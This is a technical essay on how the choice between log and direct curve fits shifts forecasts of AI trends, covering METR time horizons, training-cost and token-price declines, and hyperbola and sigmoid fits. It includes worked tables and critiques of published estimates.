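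The maintainers' times come from only a few fixes to METR's own code. Still, the last three rows show that quoting a date for "one-month AI" is risky without naming the tasks, the people whose completion times were used, and the success rate.

### Growth rates by period

In January 2026, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods, measured on both its enlarged task set and the earlier one. The last column below applies each new doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon, starting from the model's release in November 2025.

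| Models included | Doubling time, earlier tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the date by 17 months. Both trends in the first row use the old horizons for models released before 2023, so their near-perfect agreement is limited evidence that the old and new tasks give the same trend. METR estimates that growth since 2023 is about 20% faster with the new tasks. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

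A direct fit also chooses a period, without announcing it. Suppose developers release models at a steady rate along an exponential curve with doubling time D. Because the weights grow with the square of the horizon, the share of the total weight that falls on the last x days is

1 − 4^(−x/D)

In a direct fit, half the weight falls on the most recent half of a doubling time, and 99% on the most recent 3.3 doubling times. That 99% covers 21 months if the doubling time is 196.5 days, and less than ten months if it is 88.6 days. A direct fit to every model since 2019 could therefore be described as a seven-year trend even though it mostly reflects the last year or two.

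### Choices in the first fit

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalised large values of β, which made every model's success curve slightly too flat. A strong model completes most of the tasks, so the data fix its curve at short task lengths, and flattening the curve moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks. For weak models, the crossing tends to move to shorter tasks. METR's correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so it reduced the trend's slope as well as its level.

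In the five-model example, cutting Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% delays the log fit's forecast date by about five weeks and the direct fit's by about seven months.

The assumed shape of the success curve can also distort horizon estimates. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve slope more gently, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply to match the results on harder tasks.

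Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimated 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35% and changed those of most older models less. The version that best predicted results on held-out tasks used the same slope, β, for every model, which suggests that the separate slope estimates are largely noise.

Task lengths have errors too. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It thinks about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest tend to be overestimated, which raises the horizons of the models that can complete them. One attempt to correct for this lowered frontier horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

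Such an error changes the long-run slope only slightly but affects the recent slope more. A 30% cut removes half a doubling, which is about 4% of the 13 doublings from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 but nearly 9% of the six from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. METR acknowledges that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort the estimate of how much growth accelerated in 2025.

The fitted trend depends more on the oldest model's horizon than METR suggests. In its note on limitations, METR argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, because the slope is similar. In the small series of GPT-2 plus five later models, a half-second horizon would give a doubling time of 163 days, and a three-second horizon would give 196 days. GPT-2 has less influence on METR's own fit, which uses twelve frontier models, including GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but as the oldest point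 it still has more influence than most.

### Is ten times longer always ten times harder?

METR assumes in fitting its curve that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of joined segments, that could only rise or stay level. They estimated a single spline for all 26 AI models in METR's data. They also fitted a fuller model from item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty from the same answers.

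The spline is close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on a log chart.

Both of their statistical models predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's curve with a shared slope, on all twelve measures they calculated. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these AI models lie outside METR's 95% intervals. In a flat region, a small gain in ability, or a small error in estimating it, produces a large change in the measured horizon.

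None of this uses release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not dispute the exponential trend. But it makes differences between periods harder to interpret. GPT-4o, near the start of the post-2024 series, had a horizon of about five minutes, so the fast growth measured since then includes a range where extra minutes were easy to gain. Some of the apparent speed-up might come from the tasks, though the re-estimate doesn't establish how much.

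The one-month forecast also depends on a second extrapolation. No task in the suite took people longer than about 30 hours, so nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line with task length up to 167 hours. If difficulty rises more steeply in that range, horizons will grow more slowly even if ability improves at the same pace as before, and if it levels off, horizons will jump.

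### The limits of measurement in late 2026

METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours affects any fit. A model that completes nearly every task gives only a lower bound on its time horizon, which neither a log fit nor a direct fit can use directly. Entering 16 hours as the value makes growth look too slow, and leaving the model out discards the best performer. A censored regression avoids both errors. It uses the probability of the observed value for each model with a measured horizon, and the probability that the horizon exceeds 16 hours for a model known only to be above that level. This requires an assumption about the spread around the trend, and the calculation is natural on a log scale.

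METR changed its suite in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the change in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and say that the capabilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 16-hour warning concerned the previous suite. Joining horizons from the new tasks to the old series will raise the same problem as the reused GPT-2 figure,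 because a change of tasks can look like a change in growth.

### Percentage scores

Because percentage scores stop at 100%, analysts usually fit the trend to their logits instead. The logit is the logarithm of the odds:

logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s))

The logit of a score s is 0 when s is 50%, and it has no upper or lower limit. If the logit rises in a straight line with slope k, the score follows an S-shaped curve with a relative growth rate of k·(1 − s). At a score of 5% this rate is nearly k, so the curve looks exponential at first. The rate falls to half of k at 50% and a twentieth of k at 95%.

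When benchmark scores follow an S-curve, a log fit of raw scores extends the early exponential growth past the maximum possible score. A log fit of error rates assumes instead that the share of wrong answers falls by the same factor every year, which becomes true only near the top of the curve. When fitted to low scores, the error-rate fit predicts progress that is much too slow.

In this invented example, the best score on a benchmark was 20% last year and is 40% now. Each method below fits a curve that passes exactly through both values.

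| What grows steadily | Score in three years | Wait for 90% | Wait for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the score | 320% | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Score itself | 100% | 2.5 years | 3.0 years |
| Logit of the score | 93% | 2.7 years | 5.1 years |
| Log of the error rate (falling) | 75% | 6.2 years | 14.2 years |

The transformation also changes how much each point influences the fit. On the logit scale, moving from 98% to 99% is as large a step as moving from 50% to 67%, although on a 100-question test it is only one more correct answer. Fitting the S-curve by least squares on the original scores weights each score s roughly by the square of s·(1 − s), so a score of 50% gets about 160 times the weight of a score of 98%. The analogous fit to exponential data gives the most weight to the largest values. If the only noise is chance variation on a fixed number of questions, the best weights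 on the logit scale are proportional to s·(1 − s), so a score of 50% should get about 13 times the weight of a score of 98%.

The logit formula also sets the maximum score at 100%. METR's note on limitations gives the example of a benchmark where scores stall at 98% because the remaining tasks are broken. The analyst would have to know this ceiling beforehand and replace 1 − s in the formula with 0.98 − s.

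If a model's time horizon grows exponentially, its success rate on tasks of a fixed length follows an S-curve. In METR's first fit, the logit of success on a task of length t is β·(ln h − ln t), where h is the time horizon. If ln h rises by b a year, the logit rises by β·b, whatever the length of the task. With a β of 0.86 and a doubling time of 207 days, that is 1.05 a year, so success on tasks of one length would take 5.6 years to climb from 5% to 95%. With a doubling time of 88.6 days, it would take 2.4 years. Scores on benchmarks that mix short and long tasks take longer to climb over the same range.

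### Converting scores into horizons

Kwa and colleagues used this relationship to calculate horizons from published results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Annotators had sorted the problems into broad ranges by how long an engineer would need to solve them. The researchers gave each range a typical length, from 3.9 minutes for the easiest to eight hours for the hardest, and fitted the usual success curve to the results of each of six models released between November 2023 and December 2024. The horizons doubled about every 70 days.

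Refitting the published horizons for those six models shows how much of this speed comes from the benchmark and how much a direct fit would have overstated it.

| Horizons measured on | Doubling time, log fit | Doubling time, direct fit |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | 155 days | 126 days |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70 days | 30 days |

The log fit probably overstates the growth rate on SWE-bench Verified because the annotators underestimated how long the easy problems take. When METR paid contractors to solve four problems from the easiest range, they took a geometric mean of 33 minutes, more than eight times the assumed 3.9. Weak models solve mostly easy problems, so their time horizons came out too short. Claude 3 Opus's horizon was less than a minute on SWE-bench Verified, compared with more than six minutes on METR's tasks. An error at the low end steepens a log fit, as it did in the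 simulated trade data.

The direct fit gives little weight to those small values but does no better, because it follows the last two models. These are Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and o1, released six weeks apart with horizons of 17 and 51 minutes.

### Ability indices and straight lines

Item-response theory can combine results from many benchmarks and doesn't require timing people on the tasks. In its simplest form, the logit of a model's probability of answering a question correctly is the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the fit estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this idea. Nguyen and Fithian point out that its units are harder to interpret than METR's hours.

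Some capability indexes have an arbitrary zero point and unit size, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do. A percentage increase in such an index is meaningless, because adding 100 to every score would change it. An exponential fit would also depend on where zero is set, but a straight-line fit would not. The ratio of two slopes depends on neither the zero point nor the unit, so an analyst can sensibly say that an index is rising twice as fast as before.

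Nguyen and Fithian found that, with the best choice of zero point and unit, the abilities in their fuller model matched the logarithm of METR's time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own re-estimated horizons did. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of METR's horizons is therefore nearly the same as fitting one to ability, and the exponential appears when METR converts ability into hours.

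METR used the index in a 2026 investigation of how much Anthropic's AI systems speed up its own research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), explains that the line through Anthropic's test scores becomes about twice as steep from October 2025. METR estimates that the pace of progress increased by a factor of 1.3 to 3. This result also depends on which models are included. With public models alone, the scores could also fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the increase at about 1.9 times with the latest internal models included, up from an earlier estimate of 1.7, and adds that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. That date extrapolates a slope measured over about a year, and METR knows the size of the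 slope only to within a factor of about two.

Other forecasters convert index scores back into hours. They fit the logarithm of the horizon against the index for models that have both, then use that fit to estimate horizons for newer models that have only an index score. The conversion magnifies small errors. If the index rises 14 points a year while horizons double every 88.6 days, each doubling corresponds to about 3.4 points, so an index score that is two points too high raises the predicted horizon by about 50%.

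Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such extrapolations with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, OpenAI's horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This counts against reading the extrapolated hours as a forecast of what AI can do in an ordinary research job. It doesn't refute the trend on METR's tasks, because four months is a short test and internal work differs from those tasks in more than length.

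## Fits to training costs and falling prices

Training costs have risen along with compute, while the price of using a model of a given ability has fallen. Analysts fit exponentials to both. A direct fit follows the newest training costs and the oldest prices most closely, because those are the largest values.

### The billion-dollar training run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of 41 models released from October 2015 to December 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at release. Its main measure covers only the final training run. It adds the cost of electricity to the value the chips lost during the run, rather than their full price, because developers can reuse them. A log fit gave growth of 2.4× a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9).

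The study's forecast starts from GPT-4, the most expensive model in its data at $40 million. A billion dollars is 25 times as much. If costs grow 2.4 times a year, reaching it takes ln 25/ln 2.4, or 3.7 years from March 2023. The study forecasts that the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The table repeats the calculation with other growth rates and definitions of cost from the same study.

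| Cost of GPT-4 | Growth per year | Date for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million (main measure) | 2.4× | November 2026 |
| $40 million | 2.0× (lower limit) | November 2027 |
| $40 million | 2.9× (upper limit) | March 2026 |
| $40 million | 3.0× (trend without Google's own chips) | February 2026 |
| $80 million (cloud rental prices, about twice as high on average) | 2.5× | December 2025 |
| $800 million (buying the hardware outright) | 2.5× | June 2023 |

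The definition of cost affects the forecast date more than the growth rate does. If "billion-dollar training run" refers to the price of the cluster, the forecast date is more than three years earlier than the study's.

The main measure also contains a fitted trend. To estimate how fast hardware loses value, Cottier and colleagues assumed that AI chip performance per dollar improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every 26 months. The hardware cost of a run is roughly proportional to that rate, so a 10% error in it could move the billion-dollar date by up to six weeks.

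Individual models scatter widely around the line, which explains 58% of the variance in log cost. If the release dates were evenly spread, a typical model would be about a factor of six above or below the line, equal to two years of growth. Starting from GPT-4 instead of the line therefore probably moved the forecast date earlier, though a record holder is a reasonable starting point for predicting the next record.

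Epoch AI's later growth rates are higher. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to 2.8× a year, and the Epoch AI dashboard now gives 3.5×. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, costs growing at these rates would reach $1 billion in April 2026 and October 2025, respectively.

Published cost estimates have grown more slowly than any of these rates. A chart by Poleg, which draws on Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, shows the costliest run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. Ten times GPT-4's cost is about $400 million, whereas growth of 2.4× a year would have given about $730 million by then. At that rate, costs would take about another year to grow from $400 million to $1 billion, so the 2024 projection looks several months too early.

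But the database has cost estimates for only some models, and a more expensive run may be missing from it. Developers can afford one. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a billion-dollar run would have taken about a tenth of that. The total covers the whole company, including the computing that serves its customers, and doesn't show how much any single run cost.

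### Why old prices dominate a direct fit

AI developers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word. Epoch AI recorded each new low in the price of models that score at least as well as GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The lowest price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. In a direct fit, the first price has about 80,000 times the weight of the last.

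The table compares Epoch AI's log fit with a direct fit to the same seven prices.

| Date | Lowest price | Log fit | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $20.00 | $10.01 | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | $2.00 | $4.84 | $2.01 |
| November 2023 | $0.75 | $0.76 | $0.006 |
| March 2024 | $0.50 | $0.31 | $0.0003 |
| May 2024 | $0.13 | $0.19 | $0.00007 |
| July 2024 | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.00001 |
| October 2024 | $0.07 | $0.06 | $0.000002 |

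The direct fit matches the first two prices almost exactly, which takes up both its parameters, and its values for the other five are close to zero. Its curve falls by a factor of about 6,300 a year, compared with 16 for the log fit, and by October 2024 it is about 35,000 times too low. In dollars, though, its largest error is only 74 cents, while the log fit is off by $10 on the first price.

The direct fit exaggerates the decline in this series because prices fell unusually fast at the start. They dropped tenfold in the first 14 weeks, then by a further factor of 29 over the next 19 months. When a decline speeds up, the direct fit understates it.

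### A decline that speeds up

In this invented example, the price of a service starts at $100 and falls by 20% in the first year and by 75% in the fourth.

| Year | Price | Log fit | Direct fit | Approximate share of weight in the direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $145 | $107 | 51.7% |
| 1 | $80 | $69 | $68 | 33.1% |
| 2 | $50 | $33 | $43 | 12.9% |
| 3 | $20 | $16 | $27 | 2.1% |
| 4 | $5 | $8 | $17 | 0.1% |

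The log fit reaches $1 after 6.7 years and the direct fit after 10.3. If the price kept falling by 75% a year, it would reach $1 after 5.2 years. Both forecasts are too late, but the direct fit is much worse because it starts extrapolating from $17 when the price is already $5.

An analyst could also record how much of the service a dollar buys, which is the reciprocal of the price. A log fit gives the same date either way, since ln(1/y) = −ln y. A direct fit gives more weight to larger values, so fitting the amount per dollar favors the latest data instead of the earliest. This fit reaches the $1 target after 5.3 years, five years earlier than the direct fit to the price.

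The GPT-3.5 prices have the same problem. This table gives the date at which each fit reaches one cent per million tokens.

| Quantity fitted | Method | Price falls each year by a factor of | Date for $0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, or tokens per dollar | Log fit | 16 | May 2025 |
| Price | Direct fit | 6,300 | October 2023 |
| Tokens per dollar | Direct fit | 10 | August 2025 |

The first direct fit's date falls a year before the end of the data, when the lowest price was still seven times the target. The second fit's date is sensible, but only because taking the reciprocal happened to give the most weight to the end of the series. A forecast shouldn't depend on whether the analyst used dollars per token or tokens per dollar.

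### The argument over GPU trends

Studies of computer hardware usually record performance per dollar, which rises over time. In an online discussion of this trend for graphics processors (GPUs), which now run most AI, a reader advised against weighting all points equally. The reader pointed out that plain least squares treats an error of 100,000 transistors the same for a 1970s chip with 10,000 transistors as for a later chip with 100 million. The reader recommended either weighting each point by its variance or fitting a straight line to the logs.

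The advice was sound, but it misdescribed the analysis. One of the analysts replied that they had fitted a line to the logs and weighted the points by the square root of y, because the data did not look straight on a log scale. The effect of these weights depends on the software. If the software multiplies the squared residual by the square root of y, a chip with 10,000 times the performance per dollar counts 100 times as much. Some fitting functions instead apply the weight before squaring the residual, so the chip counts 10,000 times as much, as it would in Vega's trend lines.

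The analyst then posted an unweighted version, which the reader thought looked much more like a good fit for a single exponential. The reader added that anyone unhappy with an exponential could change the curve, for instance by joining two exponentials at some date. This is better than adjusting the weights, because a second slope lets readers see and question a change in growth rate that a weighted line would hide. Another reader suggested a cause for one such change: GPUs may have improved unusually fast from 2007 to 2012 because makers were turning them from graphics chips into general-purpose ones.

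### Published price trends

The main published estimates of falling AI prices all use logs, yet they differ enormously.

| Estimate | Price measured | Use of logs | Decline per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all data | Cheapest tokens at a fixed score | Log fit | 50× (median) | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2024 | Cheapest tokens at a fixed score | Log fit | 200× (median) | 5 months |
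| *The Price of Progress* | Running a whole benchmark at a fixed score | Regression on log price | 5× to 10× | 12 to 17 months |
| *The Price of Intelligence* | All tokens on sale, adjusted for quality | Regression on log price | 1.7× | 4.5 years |

Epoch AI's two rows summarise many separate fits, one for each combination of benchmark and score, with prices falling by 9× to 900× a year. Epoch AI chose a log fit because it had a much lower BIC than a straight line through the prices. That comparison rules out a linear decline, but it doesn't test a log fit against an exponential fitted directly to the prices.

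A log fit can still be badly wrong when the series is short. For models that match GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Epoch AI has four prices from seven months of 2024: $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12. A log fit to all four gives a decline of about 880× a year. Without the last price, for a small model called Phi 4, the decline is 31× a year. A direct fit to all four gives about 40×, because a price as low as 12 cents has little effect on it. Epoch AI accepted series with as few as four points and warned that its fastest trends might not last.

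Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put all scores on a benchmark into one regression:

ln P = β₀ + β₁·logit(s) + β₂·t

where P is the price of running the whole benchmark, s is the model's score and β₂ is the growth rate of the price at a fixed score. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. Including the dropped models cut the decline by almost half.

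They offer three explanations for finding a slower decline than Epoch AI did. First, their prices account for the extra tokens that newer models use, especially reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before they answer. Second, their fits include nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Both explanations are plausible, although Epoch AI left out reasoning models and found that its evaluation costs had fallen at similar rates to its token prices. Third, their data start later and miss an unusually fast early period. But Epoch AI's median decline rose from 50× to 200× a year when it removed the data from before 2024, which suggests that the early period was slower. The later start could therefore explain the gap only if the decline slowed during 2025, after Epoch AI's data end.

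The single β₂ also doesn't show how much the rate of price decline varies with the level of ability. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted each band of GPQA Diamond scores separately, the price fell 31× a year in the highest band and 1.7× in the lowest. A tenfold fall takes eight months at the first rate and more than four years at the second. Meanwhile, the price of running the best available model rose by 3× to 18× a year, because developers kept releasing larger models that used more tokens. A forecast that AI will become cheap therefore needs to specify a level of ability.

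Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers. It regresses log price on a measure of each model's capability and estimates a separate price level for each month, so it doesn't assume that prices fall exponentially. From January 2025 to July 2026, the log of the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. The corresponding decline was 0.07 in an index that only follows the prices of models already on sale. The quality-adjusted decline is far slower than the other two partly because the index covers the whole market instead of the cheapest models. But even among models in roughly the top quarter of capability, the log of the lowest price fell by only 0.84 a year, which is a 2.3-fold drop in price.

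Zhu's yearly rate is the total change divided by the length of the period, so it depends only on the first and last months, like the growth rate in a random-walk forecast. Fitting a straight line to the monthly logs gives 0.58. The choice of end points changed the rate considerably. Zhu's first version ran to August 2026 and reported 0.73, but the source of the prices changed that month, and the median price of models listed in both July and August did not change. Moving the start one month later, to February 2025, lowers the rate to 0.43. Half of the total decline occurred in two months, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu concludes that such a rate describes the period it covers but does not support a forecast.

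The choice of capability measure had a comparable effect. Leaving out six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, cut the yearly decline from 0.51 to 0.34. The decline changed even though the ranking of the models barely did, because the regression uses the distances between models as well as their order.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of completing a task, which depends on both the number of tokens a model uses and the price per token. The regression uses a moving window of months, and which of two price series falls faster depends on the length of the window.

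| Window | Months covered | Quality-adjusted price per task, yearly log change | Price per task of models already on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 (−0.16 to +1.75) | +0.08 |
| 13 months | March to July 2026 | −0.48 (−1.45 to +0.62) | −0.23 |

Adjusting for quality makes prices rise faster with the shorter window and fall faster with the longer one. The longer window takes more months to fill, so its series also starts later, and the reversal could come from either the window length or the start date. The intervals for the quality-adjusted prices and for their differences from the unadjusted prices all include zero. The token counts are also weak evidence, because Zhu applied a single measurement from summer 2026 to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the result, reported in the first version of the study, that the price per task had stopped falling.

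## Comparing an exponential with other curve shapes

Most of the forecasts so far assume exponential growth, so the choice of fit changes only the rate and the date. Some analysts ask whether another shape suits the data better. A hyperbola grows ever faster and becomes infinite at a finite date, while a sigmoid, or S-curve, levels off at a ceiling. The usual test compares how closely each curve fits the data. This comparison is misleading if one curve was fitted directly to the data and the other to its logarithms, because the two fits minimise different measures of error.

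This happened twice with METR's time horizons, six months apart. One analysis concluded that horizons would soon become infinite, and the other that they might soon stop growing.

### The hyperbola of August 2025

Shortly after METR published its measurement of GPT-5, an analyst on an online forum fitted the horizons with

H = C/(s − t)^q

where s is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite and q sets how abruptly it gets there. The idea came from physics, where some quantities diverge in this way. An infinite horizon would mean that AI could do software tasks of any length, which the analyst distinguished from a full technological singularity. With q = 2, the hyperbola had a much smaller squared error than an exponential and reached infinity on 6 May 2026.

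The analyst had published the code, and a reader noticed that it used a direct fit for the hyperbola and a log fit for the exponential. The reader then fitted each curve both ways.

| Curve | Fit | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola (q = 2) | Direct | 0.2088 |
| Exponential | Log | 1.2915 |
| Exponential | Direct | 0.1067 |
| Hyperbola | Log | About 6.9 |

In the original comparison, the exponential's error was six times the hyperbola's. With direct fits for both curves, the exponential's error was about half the hyperbola's, and with log fits for both, it was less than a fifth. The analyst checked the code, agreed, and put a correction at the top of the post.

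In the original results, the hyperbola's error kept falling as q rose, up to q = 40. A hyperbola's growth rate is q/(s − t), which barely changes over the period of the data if q is large and s is far away. The curve at q = 40 is therefore close to an exponential, so the falling error hinted that the data favored a nearly exponential shape. The analyst had stopped at q = 3 because of an assumption unrelated to the data, that an infinite horizon should arrive within a few months of a one-month horizon.

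The reader's direct exponential has b = 1.8421 and equals 1 on 27 February 2025. The unit must be hours, because that puts the curve at 135 minutes on GPT-5's release date, close to the 138 minutes METR measured on the tasks it used at the time. The doubling time is 137 days, and the curve reaches 167 hours in early December 2027. That is about a year and a half before the mid-2029 date Kwa and colleagues got from a log fit. The choice of fit can't explain the whole gap, because their data ended with o3 and the reader's included GPT-5.

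The published dates are enough to reconstruct each hyperbola and see what it implied for two later models.

| Curve (direct fit) | Date for 167 hours | Date for an infinite horizon | Claude Opus 4.5, minutes | Claude Opus 4.6, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, q = 1 | November 2025 | November 2025 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | April 2026 | May 2026 | 383 | 1,255 |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 302 | 602 |
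| Hyperbola, q = 5 | December 2026 | December 2027 | 267 | 446 |
| Exponential | December 2027 | Never | 234 | 338 |
| Measured | | | 289 | 719 |

On GPT-5's release date, the exponential and the first four curves in the table all give a time horizon between 135 and 141 minutes. METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, which is too wide to distinguish between them. But the dates they predict for a one-month horizon span more than two years.

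The curves with q = 1 and q = 2 failed because they predicted that a model would be able to do tasks of unlimited length by May 2026, and none could. But the hyperbola with q = 3 came closer than the exponential to the results for both later models. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's enlarged task set, and without the public tasks it falls to 431 minutes, which is nearer to the curve with q = 5.

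These results are evidence that growth was faster than the exponential predicted, but they don't establish that it was hyperbolic. A plain exponential that starts from GPT-5's 138 minutes and doubles every 88.6 days, METR's later estimate for models since 2024, gives 324 and 573 minutes for the two models. This isn't a forecast, because METR's estimate already includes Claude Opus 4.5, but it gives similar numbers without implying that the time horizon ever becomes infinite.

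The reader tried two other curves. A double exponential, in which the logarithm grows exponentially, looked almost the same as the exponential over the data period and had a similar error, but predicted much faster growth afterwards. A sigmoid had a smaller error, partly because of its extra parameters, and predicted much slower growth.

### The sigmoid of February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) used a sigmoid to argue that a plateau was as plausible as continued growth. Kwa and colleagues had also considered a sigmoid but found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted

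h = γ/(1 + exp(−(δ₁t + δ₂)))

to 15 record-setting models by minimising the squared error of the horizons themselves. Their curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential.

METR's exponential is a log fit, so this comparison has the same mismatch as the one from the previous August. This time the mismatch is acknowledged in the paper, where Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the methods minimise different losses. They also note that their own models have more parameters.

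Their results don't include an exponential fitted directly to the same 15 horizons. Its error would have to lie between the two published figures, 27.37 and 339.93. It can't be higher because a direct fit minimises this error, and it can't be lower because a sigmoid with a very high, distant ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best sigmoid always fits at least as well. Part of the gap between the published figures therefore comes from the fitting method, and the rest from the sigmoid's shape and third parameter, but we can't tell how large each part is without the direct fit's error.

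Other numbers in the paper show how much the loss function matters. Ge and colleagues proposed a model in which a system's horizon is the product of two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning added later. They tried three growth curves for each technology and fitted the parameters to pass-or-fail results on individual tasks.

| Model | Fitted to | Mean squared error of the horizons |
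|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons | 27.37 |
| Two technologies, sigmoid growth | Task results | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | Logs of horizons | 339.93 |
| Two technologies, flexible splines | Task results | 511.80 |
| Two technologies, exponential growth | Task results | 2,874.67 |

The two-technology exponential becomes METR's single exponential if reasoning contributes almost nothing, so it would fit at least as well if both were fitted to minimise the same error. Yet its error in the table is more than eight times the single exponential's. Only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise that error, so the ranking is weak evidence about which curve shape fits best.

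#### The ceiling

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On the old tasks, METR measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released seven weeks before the inflection on 6 June 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released five weeks after it. The curve was therefore at roughly 100 minutes at the inflection, so its ceiling is roughly 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling. Anthropic released it five days after OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest of the 15 fitted models. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes on the same tasks, compared with 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the sigmoid missed Claude Opus 4.5 by only 60 minutes, that would add 3,600 to the sum of squared errors, almost nine times the total for all 15 fitted models. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the measurement alone did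 not rule out the ceiling, but including it would have changed the curve a great deal.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, the date printed on the preprint. Its horizon of about 12 hours is more than three times the ceiling, and even the lower end of its interval, about five hours, is above it. METR later reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Both models' horizons come from the enlarged task set, but the change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, so it can't explain a gap this large.

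Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks this forecast first among misidentified sigmoids, ahead of repeated predictions that solar power was about to level off. The criticism of the single sigmoid is fair, but the same model's result was also well above METR's long-run exponential. That curve reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 and doubles every 207 days, so it gives only about two and a half hours for February 2026.

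The two-technology model is harder to judge. It places the inflection points in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. Testing the plateau requires reliable time-horizon measurements from late 2026, when the leading models were beyond the range that METR's old tasks could measure. Ge and colleagues say that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would restart growth, so the forecast depends on a judgement about research that can't be made by fitting a curve.

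*Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, changes the title from a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially to a statement that they are not. Its abstract still places the inflection point of the fitted sigmoid in the past, and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

#### How long trends last

For someone who doesn't understand what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten suggests a rule of thumb known as Lindy's Law. The median guess for how much longer a trend will last is the time it has lasted already. With a Pareto distribution, the chance that a trend of age T ends within another x years is

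x/(T + x)

If the trend in AI began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and the chance that it would end within two years was 2/9, or 22%.

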